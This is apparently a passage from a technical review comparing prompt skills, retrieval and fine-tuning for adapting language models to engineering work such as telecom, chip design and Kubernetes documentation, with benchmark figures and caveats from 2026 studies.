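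The gain also varied with length, as compact skills added 19.0 points, standard-length ones 21.5 and comprehensive ones 0.7. Skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, including a cruise-control task where it fell by 5.6 points. In the failures that Li and colleagues examined, the skill often prescribed a more elaborate method than the task needed.

Procedures written by a model can help when they record work that has been checked independently of the model. Chalef and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt each task, and their service wrote procedures from the attempts that passed the benchmark's checker. GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash then did the same tasks with and without the procedures. The procedures raised success rates in all 26 comparisons, by 4.5 to 18.8 points. On simulated bank support, the gain was 17.0 points for tasks that Opus 5.5 had solved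 every time and 0.6 points for tasks it had never solved. The test therefore shows mainly that procedures help a cheaper model repeat work that Opus 5.5 has already solved. It comes from the company that sells the service.

Listing all 62 procedures added about 2,300 tokens to every model call on a benchmark with short tasks, where tokens per solved task rose by 11.5% to 43.5% in seven of nine comparisons. On the longer banking tasks, tokens per solved task fell by 7.0% to 44.6%.

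*Trace2Skill* (Du and Pinckney, 2026) took a similar approach to chip design at NVIDIA. The researchers chose eight hard Verilog tasks that an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had failed on every attempt. After each new batch of attempts, GPT-5 summarised the lessons and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the instructions for that task. With the rewritten instructions and limited feedback from the checker, the agent solved six of the eight tasks and passed 33.6% of its attempts. With the same feedback but the original instructions, it solved two and passed 12.5%. The agent had 80 attempts per task with the rewritten instructions and only four with the originals, which explains some of the difference in tasks solved. The researchers did not test the instructions on new tasks, because earlier trials had suggested that they would transfer poorly.

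Other work supports that caution. Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026) found in *Break It Down, Pass It On* that skills agents wrote for whole tasks mostly lowered the agents' results on other tasks, while skills for smaller steps raised them on average. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Agent Skills* that skills kept the agent to a stable procedure in 65.7% of cases and supplied missing knowledge in 4.5%. A skill is therefore a poor substitute for retrieving the clause that contains a new limit.

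### Training a model for telecom work

In *TelecomGPT-R1*, released in September 2026, Wang, Wu and colleagues trained models for telecom engineering, starting from open-weight Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion weights. They prepared 104,880 examples of four kinds of work: matching a topic to the responsible 3GPP working group; answering questions on telecom knowledge; reasoning about formulas, code and tables; and diagnosing network faults.

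The models first trained on 92,380 worked answers whose results a program had verified. They then trained on 12,500 questions by reinforcement learning, with partial credit for sound steps on the two hardest kinds of task. An answer with the right calculations and diagnosis but the wrong option earned half credit, while an unsupported guess earned nothing for its reasoning.

The 27B model's average on seven telecom benchmarks rose from 64.2% to 80.5% after the worked answers and to 89.6% after the practice. General models did much worse, but the comparison has a flaw. The TelecomGPT-R1 models took an easier version of the test on reading tables, on which even the untrained Qwen3.5-27B scored 84.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro is listed with 48.0%. The last column leaves that test out:

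| Model | Average of seven tests | Average without the table test |
|---|---|---|
| TelecomGPT-R1-27B | 89.6% | 89.9% |
| AT&T's internal model (8.3B) | 86.0% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 75.6% | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.3% | 78.4% |
| GPT-5 | 71.9% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 64.2% | 60.7% |

TelecomGPT-R1 loses its lead over AT&T's model but stays about ten points ahead of the best general model. Part of that advantage may come from training examples that the researchers wrote in the same formats as the tests, though they removed exact matches with test items. For fault diagnosis, where the score rose from 52.4% to 99.0%, they produced the training answers with fixed rules that a program can run. They did not report giving those rules to a general model in its prompt, or letting one search the standards.

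In the same project, training on 1% of the data, about 1,050 examples, improved the 9B model from 53.7% to 62.2%. It reached 74.1% with 10% of the data and 83.4% with all of it. Training on one kind of task did little for performance on the other three and sometimes reduced it, while training on a mix of all four improved results on each.

Some of the knowledge that training stored in the model first came from prompt context. When GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote reasoning for the working-group questions, they produced an acceptable version for only about half of them, even when they had the right answer. After the researchers identified the missing facts and added them to the prompt, every question had at least one acceptable version.

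Unlike the domain-trained models in the 5G threat study, TelecomGPT-R1 was trained on the kinds of task used to test it, which may explain its much larger gains.

### Light training inside a retrieval system

A team can also keep its retrieval system and train only the model that writes the answers. Palnikov and Gavrilova (2026), in *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation*, did this for the documentation of Kubernetes, software that manages groups of servers. They used LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. The training set had 3,614 checked questions and answers. F1 here measures the overlap between the words of an answer and those of the reference:

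| Model | F1 before training | F1 after | Memory in use | Time per answer | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.1% | 59.7% | 12.8 GB | 0.60 s | 53 minutes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.5% | 61.7% | 21.9 GB | 0.66 s | 69 minutes |

After less than an hour of training on one GPU, the small model matched a larger model that had not had this training and needs about 9 GB more memory. Training also raised, by 5 to 8 percentage points, the share of answers that a judging model found well supported by the passages.

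Retrieving more text helped the larger model about as much as training did. Giving the trained 8B model four passages instead of one raised its F1 from 60.0% to 63.2% and added about 0.12 seconds per question. Palnikov and Gavrilova sorted 100 imperfect answers from the trained models by cause. In 53, the model failed to reproduce an exact command, version or field name, and in 19, the search missed the right passage. A program that copies exact names from the passage might fix many of the 53 without further training.

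### Training and retrieval since 2023

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia et al., 2023) tested models of about seven billion parameters and found that retrieving passages worked better than training on the same material, including for events after the models' training cutoff. Training on many paraphrases of a fact worked better than training on one version, but still fell short of retrieval.

In the same year, NVIDIA's ChipNeMo project trained Llama 2 models further on the company's chip-design documents and code. The trained models did better than the general models they came from at answering engineers' questions, writing scripts for design tools and summarising bugs. The question-answering assistant also used retrieval. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026) lists ChipNeMo among the early studies that showed the value of training for chip work, alongside RTLCoder,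 a small Verilog model that beat GPT-3.5.

Since then general models have improved so much that some of the early chip benchmarks no longer separate them well. Training has also changed, from reading raw text to practising tasks whose answers are checked. *ACE-RTL* (2026) combines retraining with prompt context. Its Verilog model, trained on 1.7 million samples, had a pass rate up to 21.45% higher than general models such as Claude 4 and GPT-5. Adding a general model that analyses failures and gives advice raised the lead over other systems to as much as 41.02%. According to *ChipArc* (2026), the combined system's score counts a task as solved if any of five trials succeeds, and each trial allows up to 30 rounds of repair.

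Recent direct comparisons disagree, largely because they trained on different material:

- *Domain Adaptation of Large Language Models for Polymer-Composite Additive Manufacturing* (2026) found retrieval much better than training, but the training used raw text without questions and answers.
- *Suppressing Domain-Specific Hallucination in Construction LLMs* (2026) tested questions on river and sediment-control standards. A trained 8B model scored 2.92, while a general 20B model scored 2.29 alone and 2.62 with retrieval from a graph. The trained model was also about twice as fast as the general one with retrieval.
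- *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) compared models with four billion weights on exam questions. Medical training helped significantly and retrieval from textbooks did not, which is what one would expect for stable knowledge that appears widely in print.
- *MCERF* (2026) reports that training GPT-4o to return the exact text of a numbered design rule improved its score by 41%. A program could look up the rule by its number instead, and would return the new text after a revision.

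Training can also teach a model when to ask for more information. In *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), small trained models were better than larger prompted ones at asking users to clarify a question after retrieval. The larger models tended to offer only some of the equally valid options in the documents. The small models kept their advantage on telecom and banking questions that were not in the training data.

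Prompts and weights also need testing together. In *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), a model trained alongside its evolving prompt scored 21.2%, while the same weights scored 17.9% with a prompt optimised for the untrained model. A team that retrains its model should therefore expect to revise its prompts too.

### Where each option has won

Written guidance has worked best when a large model already has the general ability but lacks local categories, conventions or steps. A few hundred labelled cases were enough for Ye and colleagues. Short skills written by experts have worked most consistently.

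Retrieval has worked best for facts the model lacks, especially recent or specialised ones. It also suits material that changes often or that only some staff may read.

Retraining a model has worked best on repeated tasks that have a fixed form, a program that can check the answers, and at least about a thousand good examples. It is most useful for small models that have to run on a company's own computers.

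Combining retraining with retrieval has worked best when the model was trained with retrieved passages in its prompts, as in the Kubernetes study and the later training of ChipLingo.

Several comparisons that would help an engineering team seem to be missing:

- All four options on the same model, with the same examples and documents and a similar budget. Chalef and colleagues came close with a household game, where procedures raised Qwen3-8B's score by 8.2 or 32.6 points and a published training method had raised it by 13.7. But the choice of solved example in the prompt alone moved the starting score by about 32 points, and the two teams used different test software.
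- TelecomGPT-R1 against general models that can search the 3GPP standards, with everyone taking the same version of every test.
- The full cost of a revision, including new training examples, retesting and any answers that still follow the old release.
- A small trained model against Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra with well-chosen engineering documents in the prompt.
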